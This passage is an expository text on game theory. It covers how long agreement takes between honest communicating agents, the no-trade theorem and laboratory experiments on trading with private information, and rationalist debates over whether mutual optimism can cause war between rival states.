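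One of their games extends the two-coin case to larger numbers. Each officer receives a random number from 0 to 1,023, and the commander must name the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,024. A correct answer earns 1 if the remainder is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Each officer considers all remainders equally likely, so both immediately recommend 0, and further announcements never change their recommendations. The commander is right once in 1,024 times. If the officers instead reported their numbers, which takes 20 bits, the commander would always be right.

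If the shortest fully successful conversation takes C bits, agents who reach lasting agreement may earn a reward of only about 2^(−C/2). Bedaywi and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. If some conversation of C bits earns α and no reward is negative, agents who reach lasting agreement earn at least α·2^(−C/2).

The proof again divides the pairs of observations into rectangles. A conversation of C bits produces at most 2^C of them and recommends one action in each. Let u_j be the part of α that comes from rectangle j, and let U be the total reward from the agreed action. Let s_j be the part of U earned when the first officer's observation belongs to rectangle j, whatever the second officer sees, and define t_j the same way for the second officer. Each officer considers the agreed action best whatever they observe, so u_j is at most s_j and at most t_j, and therefore u_j ≤ √(s_j·t_j).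 The products s_j·t_j add up to U² because the rectangles cover every pair of observations exactly once. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives α ≤ 2^(C/2)·U.

With more officers the guarantee gets weaker. For N of them, the factor 2^(−C/2) becomes 2^(−C(N−1)/N).

These results don't apply directly to the rivals. The exponential loss requires a large number of possible actions. When the question is whether A would win, an agreed guess is right at least half the time, and the two coins are the worst case. The results also assume common interests. An inaccurate lottery gives one rival more than its strength justifies and the other less, but the prize is still worth 1 in total and the rivals avoid a war. The loss would matter to two advisers of the same government. Bedaywi and colleagues leave the case of partly conflicting interests open.

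### A long wait for lasting agreement

Another of their games shows how long agreement can take to become lasting. Each officer receives a whole number from 1 to k. The numbers are either equal or differ by one, and each equal pair is, say, 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. The commander has to say whether the numbers are equal.

An officer who receives 1 knows that the other has 1 or 2, and gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, an officer who receives k also gives it 0.6. An officer with any other number has three possibilities for the other's number and gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/3.5, about 0.43. So officers who receive 1 or k recommend "equal" and all others recommend "different".

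Suppose k is 10 and both officers have received 4. They make their announcements at the same time.

| Round | Numbers still possible | Both recommend | Numbers ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | different | 1, 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | different | 2, 9 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | different | 3, 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | equal | 5, 6 |

Each round removes the two ends of the range and leaves a smaller version of the same game. The officers agree on the wrong answer in the first three rounds. In round 4, their numbers have become the lower end of the range, so both switch to "equal". Each then knows that the other has 4, because the only alternative, 7, is too far away.

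The number of rounds depends on how far the officers' numbers are from the nearer end, which averages about k/4. With k = 1,000, lasting agreement takes about 250 rounds on average, although an officer could report their number in full with only 10 bits. Even less would be enough if each officer said whether their number is odd or even. Since the numbers differ by at most one, they are equal exactly when the two answers match.

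This example also works when the officers announce probabilities instead of actions. At each stage, an officer's probability can take only two values, 0.6 at the ends and about 0.43 elsewhere, so announcing it reveals exactly as much as announcing an action. This is consistent with the 1/(δε²) bound, because for large k the officers' probabilities are almost certainly equal from the beginning.

If the officers were our rivals and A won when the numbers were equal, they could settle after one round, without waiting for lasting agreement, on a lottery giving A a chance between about 0.38 and 0.48. But if both had 4 and they kept talking before the draw, they would learn in round 4 that A was certain to win.

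### Finding a short conversation

In both the two-coin case and the game with odd and even numbers, two well-chosen bits achieve what agreement achieves very slowly or never. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore ask when agents can find a short, useful conversation directly. They assume only that one exists, which is weaker than the conditions above. They show that a version of the weak-learning condition for actions implies that such a conversation exists. With two actions, if one officer alone can improve on the best fixed action by 0.01 whenever that action earns 0.9 or less, some conversation of at most 180 bits earns 0.9. The two-coin case violates this condition but still has a useful two-bit conversation.

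Searching through all short conversations is infeasible, because even a one-bit message can divide n observations in 2^n ways. Choosing a conversation at random works little better. In a game with a million observations where one ideal bit earns a reward of 1, randomly dividing the observations into 1,024 groups earns at most about 0.52 on average, barely more than guessing.

Their algorithm instead finds a collection of sets of observations for each agent, chosen so that the average reward from any action on any rectangle hardly changes when one knows only which sets contain the observations. The agents report which sets contain their observations, and the third agent acts on these reports. If there are m possible actions and some conversation of C bits earns α, the algorithm finds one that earns at least α − δ with order 2^C·min(m, 2^C)/δ² bits. The number of bits does not depend on the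 number of possible observations, but the running time grows polynomially with it. For a government that knows the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^100 possible observations, so even a polynomial-time algorithm would take too long unless the problem has a more compact description.

The number of bits an efficient algorithm needs probably has to grow exponentially with C. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a conversation with perfect reward that uses fewer than about 2^C/4 bits. When C is 20, meaning 20 bits would be enough, that is about 260,000 bits.

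The proof turns the problem into colouring a network so that linked points have different colours. Two agents receive either the same point or two linked points, and must work out which. If they have a colouring, one agent sends the colour of its point and the other replies whether its own point has the same colour. Conversely, any perfect conversation of b bits gives a colouring with at most 2^b colours, and finding a valid colouring is hard even with far more colours than necessary. In the game with whole numbers, the points lie along a line, and "odd" and "even" are the two colours.

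## Why agents with a common prior should not bet against each other

Two people who give an event different probabilities can usually find a bet that both expect to profit from. If A puts its chance of winning the fight at 2/3 and B puts A's chance at 1/3, each expects to gain about 33 cents from an even $1 bet on the result. But if they have a common prior and think about why the other side is willing to bet, they should refuse. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a general version of this for all kinds of trade, and one of its examples is easy to turn into a bet between the rivals.

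### Willingness to bet as evidence

Suppose the rivals will fight anyway and are considering a side bet of $1 at even odds. A secret military exercise had one of five possible results, which give some evidence about who would win. The table gives the common prior.

| Result of the exercise | Probability of this result and A winning | Probability of this result and B winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
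| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A's spies cannot tell result 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. B's spies cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The actual result is 3, so A knows that it is 3 or 4 and puts its chance of winning at 0.20/0.30 = 2/3. B knows that it is 2 or 3 and also puts its chance of winning at 2/3. If each considers only its own information, both accept the bet.

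They also accept if they think one step further. A knows that B's spies have told B either that the result is 2 or 3, or that it is 4 or 5. B would put its chance of winning at 2/3 in the first case and 5/9 in the second, and would accept in both, so A seems to learn nothing from B's acceptance. B can reason about A in the same way.

With more steps, the bet loses its appeal:

1. B would refuse if the result were 1, because B would know this and give A a 0.8 chance. A would refuse if the result were 5.
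2. Suppose A knew only that the result was 1 or 2. If B accepted, it would have to be 2, where A's chance is 1/4, so A would refuse. In the same way, B would refuse if it knew only that the result was 4 or 5.
3. A actually knows that the result is 3 or 4. Since B would refuse if it were 4, the bet can take effect only if it is 3, where A's chance is 1/2. A therefore expects to gain nothing, and neither does B.

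Risk-neutral rivals are now indifferent to the bet, and rivals who are even slightly risk-averse both refuse it. Each side's estimate of 2/3 was correct given its own information, but each should have judged the bet by its chance of winning given that the other side also accepts. Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

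### The no-trade theorem

Suppose agents have a common prior, and their holdings are *efficient* before any private information arrives. This means that no feasible trade, even one whose terms depend on the state, would make one agent better off in expectation without making another worse off. Each agent then receives private information. The theorem is that if it is common knowledge that all of them are willing to make a particular trade, none of them strictly prefers it to not trading.

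The proof again uses M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

1. Every agent is willing to make the trade at every state in M.
2. Imagine that, before anyone received information, the agents had signed a contract to make this trade if the true state is in M and to do nothing otherwise.
3. M is a union of A's cells, and in each of them A expects the trade to be at least as good as not trading. Averaged over these cells, the contract is at least as good for A as no contract. The same holds for every other agent.
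4. If one agent strictly prefers the trade at the true state, the contract makes that agent strictly better off and nobody worse off. But then the original holdings were not efficient.

Efficiency holds automatically for a bet between two risk-neutral agents, because a bet only moves money from one to the other. If the average payment to A over M is positive, the average payment to B is negative, so it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain. Strictly risk-averse agents would not even make a trade that left them indifferent, because they would all strictly prefer to make half of it.

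Other no-trade results assume an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given the others' strategies. As *Learning and belief based trade* points out, common knowledge that everyone prefers the trade can replace this assumption.

Milgrom and Stokey's result also holds under a weaker assumption than a common prior. Risk-averse agents may start with different probabilities that A will win, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of information is if A will win and if A will lose. In his lecture slides *Trade and Information*, Morris describes this as an agreed interpretation of signals. If the agents' holdings are already efficient, they have made whatever bets their initial disagreement justified. A report that doubles one agent's odds that A will win then doubles the other's too, so it gives them no reason to bet again.

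### Disagreement without a bet

Two people who do not bet against each other may still disagree. In the military exercise example, slightly risk-averse rivals refuse the bet whatever the result was, so neither learns anything from the other's refusal. They continue to put A's chances at 2/3 and 1/3, which is consistent with Aumann's theorem because these posteriors are not common knowledge. If they followed the standard protocol instead, A would announce 2/3, B would infer that the result was 3, and both would end up at 1/2.

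Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge of the posteriors, while the no-trade theorem assumes only common knowledge that both sides are willing to trade. A trader who accepts a price might have any of a wide range of posteriors, and the other trader need not know which.

Agents can have common knowledge that they disagree and still be unable to bet. Bonanno and Nehring's survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997) contains an example that can be applied to a contest between two rivals. Suppose B knows who would win and A has no information. A's probability that a given rival would win is then 1/2, and B's is either 0 or 1. It is common knowledge that the two probabilities differ, but A doesn't know in which direction, and B would accept only bets that A would lose.

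### Prices that move without trade

Milgrom and Stokey show that market prices can change to reflect private information, even though the theorem seems to rule this out. Suppose a market sells tickets that pay $1 if A wins and others that pay $1 if B wins, and both start at 50 cents. Suppose also that the rivals receive the conflicting reports from the earlier example, where A wins only if a third country joins its side. A's source reports that the country will join, and B's less reliable source reports that it won't.

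Pooling these reports gave odds of 4 to 3 that A would win. In Milgrom and Stokey's equilibrium, the ratio of the two prices also moves from 1:1 to 4:3. The ticket on A then costs about 57 cents, matching the pooled posterior, and nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the price change makes each trader's own information redundant in every equilibrium of this kind, including those where prices do not reveal everything.

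This leaves open who moves the price. Milgrom and Stokey raise this question and say that only a model of how prices form can answer it. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, a 2021 post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that they assume the answer, because their traders can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is fair about prices, but it does not affect the no-trade theorem, whose proof does not involve them. A prediction market that pays traders for improving its forecast also avoids the difficulty, because its operator covers their gains and they do not have to win money from each other.

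### When the absence of bets implies a common prior

The simplest bet that appeals to both sides needs only two states, "A would win" and "B would win". Suppose neither rival has private information, and A's prior probability for the first state is 0.6 while B's is 0.4. Each expects to gain 20 cents from an even bet of $1. All of this can be common knowledge, and A learns nothing from B's willingness to bet, because B has no information that A lacks.

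Several economists, including Stephen Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet, proved in the 1990s that such bets always exist when there is no common prior, as Lehrer and Samet recount. With finitely many states, the agents' posteriors are consistent with a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which every agent expects to gain in every state. For two agents, the proof is mostly geometry:

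1. A prior fits A's posteriors exactly when it is a weighted average of the posteriors in A's cells. The priors that fit A's posteriors therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The same is true for B.
2. If no prior fits both agents, the two sets do not overlap, and a plane separates them. This plane gives a payment for each state whose average is positive under every prior in A's set and negative under every prior in B's.
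3. A's posterior in each cell belongs to A's set. A therefore expects to gain from receiving the payment, whichever cell it is in, and B always expects to gain from making it.

Conversely, if a prior did fit both agents, the average payment under it would have to be both positive and negative.

Economists can therefore define a common prior in terms of the agents' present beliefs, without imagining a time when nobody had private information. How restrictive this condition is depends on the information partitions. Suppose there are four states, A's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, B's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, and each agent gives positive probability to every state in its current cell. A's posteriors determine how likely state 1 is relative to 2, and state 3 relative to 4, while B's determine how likely 2 is relative to 3. Some prior always fits these three ratios, so there is no bet from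 which both agents expect to gain in every state. But if B cannot tell state 1 from 2 or 3, B's posterior also implies a ratio between 1 and 2, which may contradict A's.

*Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) includes joint work with Samet that generalises this contrast. In finite models, either every set of posteriors has a common prior, or almost any small change to the posteriors destroys it. Hellman also shows that with countably infinitely many states, a common prior still rules out bets with bounded payments that everyone expects to gain from, but the absence of such bets no longer guarantees a common prior.

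### Why people trade anyway

People do trade in enormous volumes, and much of this trade is compatible with the theorem because holdings are often inefficient to begin with. A farmer who sells grain in advance avoids the risk of a low price, and an investor who suddenly needs cash has a reason to sell shares that has nothing to do with their value. Finance models often add *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value. An informed trader can profit from them, and others can no longer assume that everyone who accepts an offer has private information.

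*No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008) quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who doubted that portfolio rebalancing could account for much of the volume in securities markets. It also describes a 1999 study by Terrance Odean of customers of a discount broker. Odean excluded trades that the customers might have made for cash, tax or rebalancing reasons, and the remaining trades lost money even before transaction costs. Customers with good private information should have done better.

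Differing priors are another possible explanation, since people who interpret the same news differently can both want to trade on it. These explanations are hard to tell apart using market data, because nobody observes the traders' beliefs or reasons for trading.

### Experiments with better-informed opponents

In the laboratory, researchers can control what each person knows and whether trade creates value. Angrisani and colleagues recruited 280 people, mostly students, for a market in an asset worth between 0 and 100 pence. Its value was the sum of two clues and random noise. Participants first spent 30 rounds learning to predict the value from the clues. They then traded for 30 rounds in groups of eight, where four people saw one clue and four saw the other. Each person named a buying price and a selling price. Any two people who saw different clues traded if one's buying price was at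 least the other's selling price.

In some treatments, each side also received a 5 pence bonus for every trade, so both could benefit from trading. The table shows the percentage of pairs that traded.

| Treatment | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no bonus | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Little noise, bonus | 35.0 | 30.7 |
| More noise, no bonus | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| More noise, bonus | 25.7 | 19.5 |
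| More noise, no bonus, everyone sees both clues | 12.5 | 10.7 |

With little noise, people at first traded about as often without a bonus as with one, so most had not worked out the no-trade argument in advance but learned from losing money. Without the bonus, the average gap between a person's buying and selling prices grew from 24 to 39 pence, and trade nearly disappeared.

People learned more slowly when there was more noise, probably because they could blame their losses on bad luck. About a tenth of pairs traded even when everyone had the same information, perhaps out of boredom or because they disagreed about how to interpret the clues. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that similar motives explain much of the remaining trade in the noisy treatment without a bonus. But in the last 15 rounds of that treatment, 19 per cent of pairs traded, compared with 12 per cent when everyone saw both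 clues. The difference was not statistically significant, but with five sessions per treatment, that is weak evidence that private information played no part.

Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, found less learning. They paired 86 Princeton students for 20 rounds as buyers and sellers of an asset worth the same to both. Each student saw a random whole number from 0 to 100, and the asset's value was the average, the minimum or the maximum of the pair's two numbers, depending on the session. Since the two numbers together determine the value exactly, rational traders should not trade even if their attitudes to risk differ. Yet between 17 and 32 per cent of pairs traded, depending on the rules.

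In sessions where the value was the average and sellers made take-it-or-leave-it offers, sellers would have gained about 14 points per round if every buyer had accepted. But they lost 4.6 points on average in the trades that took place, because the buyers who accepted had high numbers. Sellers lost money in five of the six versions. Carrillo and Palfrey explain this with a model called *cursed equilibrium*, in which people ignore the connection between other people's information and their actions. The model fits the take-it-or-leave-it sessions reasonably well.

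The version most similar to Angrisani and colleagues' market did show some decline, from 31.7 per cent of pairs in the first ten rounds to 21.7 per cent in the last ten. Participants in the London market also received more feedback, since each faced four potential partners in every round instead of one.

Betting games are closer still to the example of the military exercise. Two players receive different partitions and decide whether to accept a fixed bet that moves money between them. Angrisani and colleagues report that betting was frequent and declined only slowly in an experiment by Doron Sonsino and others. Ylva Søvik raised the stakes and had players say in advance what they would do in each of their cells. Her players bet much less often, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps of reasoning. Refusing the bet on the military exercise takes about three steps, so some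 of these players would probably have refused it and others accepted.

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, used computer mouse movements to record which payoffs players looked at in games with three information states. Players often failed to look at payoffs they needed to find the best response, and higher stakes made little difference. An earlier version, *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information*, reports only modest movement towards equilibrium over 40 trials.

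Shallow reasoning may not be the whole explanation, however. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015) discusses games in which players lose money on average. People often bet in these games even when shallow reasoning combined with a dislike of losses should have led them to refuse.

In these experiments, people came closer to the no-trade result mainly by losing repeatedly and getting quick feedback. Governments seldom fight the same rival often enough to learn this way.

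### Why a settlement lottery is not a pure bet

The no-trade theorem does not rule out a settlement between the rivals, because fighting destroys value that a lottery would save and is therefore not an efficient starting point.

Suppose A buys a ticket from B that pays 1 if A wins the fight. At price π, A expects to gain p_A − π and B expects to gain π − p_B, so their expected gains add up to

p_A − p_B.

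Now suppose they replace the fight with a lottery that gives A the prize with probability q. A expects to gain q − (p_A − c_A), and B expects to gain p_B + c_B − q. These add up to

c_A + c_B − (p_A − p_B).

A bet looks profitable to both rivals because they disagree, but the same disagreement makes a settlement look less attractive. If both knew that the result of the exercise was 3, they would agree that A's chance was 1/2, and neither would expect to gain from an even bet. But if each would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever won, an even lottery would be worth 0.05 more to each than fighting, and this could be common knowledge.

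Private information can still prevent agreement, because each side may take the other's acceptance of a lottery as a sign of weakness. The bonuses in the market experiment had a similar effect to the savings from avoiding a fight. With little noise, the most trade that Angrisani and colleagues found in any equilibrium was 2 per cent of pairs with a bonus of 2 pence, 14 per cent with 5 pence (10 per cent of the asset's average value) and 43 per cent with 8 pence. Buyers with very low clues and sellers with very high ones withdraw because they cannot expect to profit even with the bonus. Sellers then ask for more because the remaining buyers' clues point to a higher value, and buyers offer less because the remaining sellers' clues point to a lower one. When private information accounted for less of the asset's value, a bonus of 8 pence was enough for 97 per cent of pairs to trade.

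## Whether two sides that both expect to win can go to war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, that wars usually start when two countries disagree about their relative strength. He wrote that the crisis before the war "cannot be solved because both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), call this one of the most widely accepted explanations of war.

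In the basic model, two sides that both expect to win can go to war, because no lottery is acceptable to both if their estimates of who will win differ by more than the combined costs of fighting. But the no-trade theorem suggests that if a rational agent should treat the other side's willingness to bet as evidence, it should treat willingness to fight the same way.

### Fey and Ramsay's argument

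Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), turned this objection into a theorem. They make four assumptions:

1. The two sides have a common prior, and their private information forms partitions.
2. War is wasteful. A settlement divides the whole prize, while fighting costs both sides something.
3. War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either side can choose a settlement instead, and its terms may depend on the state but not on who chose it.
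4. If war is about to happen, this is common knowledge.

They conclude that war never happens in equilibrium.

The nine-state example shows how this works. Suppose the settlement is a lottery that gives A a 0.4 chance of the prize, and fighting costs each side 0.05. In state 1, A puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and expects 0.45 from fighting. B puts its own chance at 2/3 and expects about 0.617, compared with 0.6 from the lottery. If each side considers only its own information, both stand firm. But they can reason further without exchanging a word:

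1. A stands firm only in states 1 to 4, because in the others it knows it would lose.
2. If B knows that the state is 4, 5 or 6, standing firm can lead to war only in state 4, where A would win. B therefore settles.
3. A knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Since B would settle in state 4, war can happen only in states 1 to 3, where A's chance is 1/3. Fighting is then worth only 0.283 to A, so A settles too.

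The general proof is similar to Milgrom and Stokey's. Let W be the set of states where war happens. If A settled instead of standing firm in any cell of its partition, the outcome would change only in states in W. So if A's strategy is the best available, fighting must be worth at least as much to A as settling, on average over W. The same is true for B. But the two sides' payoffs from settling add up to 1, and those from fighting to less than 1, so W must be empty.

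Fey and Ramsay use the fourth assumption to ensure W is made up of whole cells for both sides. This version of the proof does not need it, because each side already takes into account that its choice matters only if the other side stands firm.

The theorem also holds for leaders who ignore part of their information, provided that they never rule out the true state and that any two sets of states they might consider possible either do not overlap or one contains the other. A leader who notices good news but overlooks bad news can meet these conditions.

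Fey and Ramsay show with an example that war is possible when the sets of states a side considers possible overlap. States 1 to 4 have prior probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8, and A would win in states 2 and 4. When the true state is 1, A considers states 1 and 2 possible. When it is 2, A considers only state 2 possible, and when it is 3, A considers states 2 and 3 possible. A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 or higher in all three cases. B knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and puts its own chance at 4/7. With costs of 0.05, both prefer fighting to an even lottery. A is too optimistic overall because it counts state 2, where it would win, in all three of its sets. The theorem about war doesn't cover A, although Aumann's theorem still does because A's information is true and A knows what it knows.

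Fey and Ramsay conclude that historians should look for causes of war other than mutual optimism. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, wanted to fight before Russia became stronger. This suggests a commitment problem, since Russia could not promise not to use its future strength. Such a problem could lead to war even if the two sides agreed about who would win.

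### Imposing a settlement on a side that prefers war

In the nine-state example, B accepts a 0.6 chance of the prize in state 1 although it expects 0.617 from fighting. The result is even less plausible in states 7 to 9, where B knows it would win. Fighting is then worth 0.95 to B, but A can still force B to take the same lottery by choosing to settle.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that this power to impose peace prevents war in Fey and Ramsay's model, not any inference about the other side's information. They show that the power prevents war even when nobody has private information. Suppose everyone knows that each side has an even chance of winning the prize and would lose 1/4 of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 1/4 of the prize to each side. If a settlement gives the first side 4/5 of the prize and the second side 1/5, the second side would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's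 model it cannot, because the first side can impose the settlement by choosing it.

The comparison with trade fails for the same reason. A trader can decline a bet and keep what they have, but a country usually cannot decline an invasion. Slantchev and Tarar's online appendix (2010) remarks that if countries could opt out this way, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

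The appendix also examines the assumption that the terms of settlement do not depend on who gives way. Suppose B would lose 0.1 by fighting instead of settling, but would gain 0.01 if it stood firm and A gave way. B then stands firm whenever it thinks the probability that A would fight is less than

0.01/(0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

War therefore happens whenever B is this confident and A turns out to be willing to fight. The theorem no longer holds if there is even a very small reward for standing firm.

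Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions so that war could happen only if both sides preferred it, which they think is what "mutual optimism" has to mean. They do not claim that the assumptions describe real crises, and in their 2011 manuscript, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, they call the 2007 model a thought experiment. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as a test of one verbal argument, but the theorem does not rule out war between our rivals, because either could attack without the other's consent.

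### A gamble on a low offer

Slantchev and Tarar describe two ways in which mutual optimism can lead rational rivals to war. A side may make a risky demand, asking for more than a strong opponent would concede, because it hopes the opponent is weak. A side may also try to prove its strength with a costly signal, such as mobilising an army, that may itself start a war.

A lottery illustrates the first. Suppose A is equally likely, under the common prior, to be strong or weak. A would win a fight with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. Only A knows which it is, so B puts A's chance of winning at 0.5. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. B offers A a lottery once, and if A refuses, they fight.

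A accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 0.65 chance of the prize if it is strong, or at least a 0.25 chance if it is weak. B has no reason to offer A any chance other than 0.65 or 0.25.

| A's chance in B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A accepts, B gets 0.35 | A accepts, B gets 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | A accepts, B gets 0.75 | They fight, B gets 0.25 | 0.50 |

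B makes the low offer, so war breaks out half the time. In general, B does this if the prior probability that A is strong is less than

(0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.8.

This war doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem. When B makes its offer, a strong A's posterior is 0.7 and B's is 0.5, but B does not know A's posterior. A's refusal reveals that A is strong, so B's posterior rises to 0.7 and the two agree. Both would now prefer any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.65 and 0.75 to war, and they fight only because B cannot make another offer.

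Fey and Ramsay deny that mutual optimism causes wars like this one, because B is no longer optimistic when the fighting starts. They say that if the two sides had a hotline, one would call the other with an offer that would prevent the war.

A call might not help. If A expected B to offer 0.65 after a refusal, a weak A would refuse the first offer too, so refusing would no longer show that A was strong. Slantchev and Tarar also consider a version in which the side making offers can always prevent war by making another one. If that side likes the existing division of the prize, it never concedes anything, because the other side cannot carry out its threat to fight. Slantchev and Tarar regard this as absurd and conclude that a realistic model must let negotiations end in war.

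They also show that a side can remain optimistic after a refusal. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and fighting still costs each side 0.05. B does best to offer A a 0.2 chance of the prize, which A accepts only if its chance of winning is 0.25. After a refusal, B puts A's chance of winning at 0.625 and would give A at most a 0.675 chance of the prize. If A's chance of winning is really 0.75, A requires at least 0.70, so no lottery is acceptable to both, even though B has learned all it can from the refusal. If B could make one more offer, it would choose 0.45 and again risk a war.

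### When either side can start a war

Fey and Ramsay replied in their manuscript that Slantchev and Tarar had made their conclusion true by definition. Slantchev and Tarar say that war happens in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic, but they define the side making the offer as optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make the low offer.

Changing one number in the example supports this criticism. If the prior probability that A is strong is 0.78 instead of 0.5, B puts A's chance of winning at 0.612, so both B and a strong A would accept a lottery that gives A a chance between 0.65 and 0.662. But B offers 0.25, because this is worth 0.36 to B on average and the safe offer is worth only 0.35. If A is strong, they fight even though their estimates were close enough for a settlement. The condition p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B guarantees that some acceptable lottery exists,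 but not that either side will offer it.

Fey and Ramsay also object that only one side has private information in this model. They prove that if the other side has even slight private information about its own strength, a weak side receiving the offer must sometimes refuse it too, so war is no longer limited to cases where that side is strong. They add that the probability of these extra refusals approaches zero as the added uncertainty shrinks. The objection therefore counts against the exact "if and only if" but not against the explanation of war as a gamble.

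In the latest version of Fey and Ramsay's model, from *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), either side can start a war alone. Peace lasts only if both accept a settlement whose terms are fixed in advance. A side now counts as optimistic if, judging only by its private information, it prefers war to this settlement.

In one example, each country may have a new weapon such as poison gas, a defence against it, or neither. These possibilities are equally likely, and each country knows only what it has. The table gives country A's chance of winning.

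| | B has the weapon | B has the defence | B has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A has the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A country with the weapon or the defence has an average chance of winning of 17/30 (about 0.567). If fighting lowers a country's payoff by 0.05 and the settlement is worth 0.5 to each side, both kinds of country are optimistic. Yet in the unique equilibrium, only countries with the weapon attack.

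A country's choice makes no difference if the other side is going to attack anyway, so a country with the defence should suppose that its opponent lacks the weapon. The defence then gives it no advantage. Two countries that both have the defence are optimistic but remain at peace. A country with the weapon attacks one that has neither, even though the other country is pessimistic.

In another example, war can break out when both sides are pessimistic. Each country has a hidden weakness with probability 1/3. A country without the weakness has a 0.65 chance of beating one that has it, and the chances are otherwise even. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the settlement is again worth 0.5. A country without the weakness wins with an average probability of 0.55, so it expects only 0.45 from war and prefers the settlement. But if it expects every opponent without the weakness to attack,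 its own choice matters only against an opponent with the weakness. War against that opponent is worth 0.55, so it attacks as well. War then breaks out with probability 8/9, though there is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

Fey and Ramsay prove two general results for models of this kind, considering only strategies that don't involve randomising. First, every equilibrium carries some risk of war if and only if one side could have private information that makes it optimistic. Second, every equilibrium with war includes at least one state where war happens even though the two sides are not both optimistic.

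These results assume fixed terms of settlement, which is a strong restriction because rivals could agree on different odds for a lottery. The 2011 manuscript does consider bargaining in which both sides are unsure of each other's strength. It claims that in this case, too, mutual optimism is not necessary for war, not sufficient, or both.

Fey and Ramsay agree with Slantchev and Tarar that rational rivals with a common prior can fight because of private information about their strength. The two pairs disagree about whether to call this cause mutual optimism, and about which model of a crisis to use in deciding. For our rivals, Slantchev and Tarar are right that the 2007 theorem does not rule out an attack by one side. Fey and Ramsay are right that conflicting estimates do not explain a war on their own, because the outcome also depends on how the rivals bargain and what each infers from the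 other's behaviour. Neither argument assumes that the rivals start from different priors, the possibility that Alastair Smith and Allan Stam used to explain war.

### Why the rivals would not announce their true estimates

In the example with one offer, a strong A could avoid the war if it could convince B that it was strong. Under the standard protocol, A would announce 0.7 and B would believe it. But a weak A would also want to announce 0.7.

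Private information alone doesn't explain why two rational states fail to share what they know when sharing it would prevent a war. The second half of Fearon's explanation of war is that each state can get a better deal by misrepresenting what it knows, so the other has reason to doubt what it says.

Suppose the rivals agree to report their estimates of A's chance of winning and to hold a lottery at the average of the two reports:

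q = (A's report + B's report)/2.

If A overstates its chance by x, its chance in the lottery rises by x/2. B gains just as much by understating A's chance by x. Suppose both believe that A's chance is 1/3 and that each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. If A reports 0.42 and B reports 1/3, the lottery gives A a chance of about 0.377, which is still below the 0.383 that B is willing to accept.

Once both sides expect such exaggeration, they have little reason to make moderate claims. If they have committed to the average, A always does best to report 1 and B to report 0. The lottery then gives each side an even chance regardless of what they know, and neither side learns anything from the other's report.

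Dishonesty can do more damage in the standard protocol, because each announcement affects the listener's beliefs. In the nine-state example, suppose the true state is 5, where A knows that it would lose. B announces 1/3, so A knows that B considers states 4, 5 and 6 possible. An honest A would announce 0. B would then know that A would lose, and would give A at most a 0.05 chance of the prize.

But if A announces 1/2 and B believes it, B rules out states 5 and 6. B concludes that the state is 4, where A is certain to win, and will accept any lottery, even one that gives A the whole prize. B should therefore not believe the announcement. If A would say 1/2 in all three of the states that B considers possible, B learns nothing and its probability stays at 1/3.

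The agreement theorems and the bound on the number of messages do not apply to such a conversation, since they require honest announcements.

Talk can still be informative if exaggerating is risky. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that a larger demand can credibly signal a willingness to fight, even when making the demand carries no penalty in itself. This works only if both sides share the gains from avoiding war. When B makes a single offer, it keeps all these gains, so a weak A gets 0.25 from the lottery, the same as from fighting, and has nothing to lose by bluffing, however likely the bluff is to start a war. If a weak A could instead expect 0.3 from the lottery, a high enough risk of war would deter it from bluffing.

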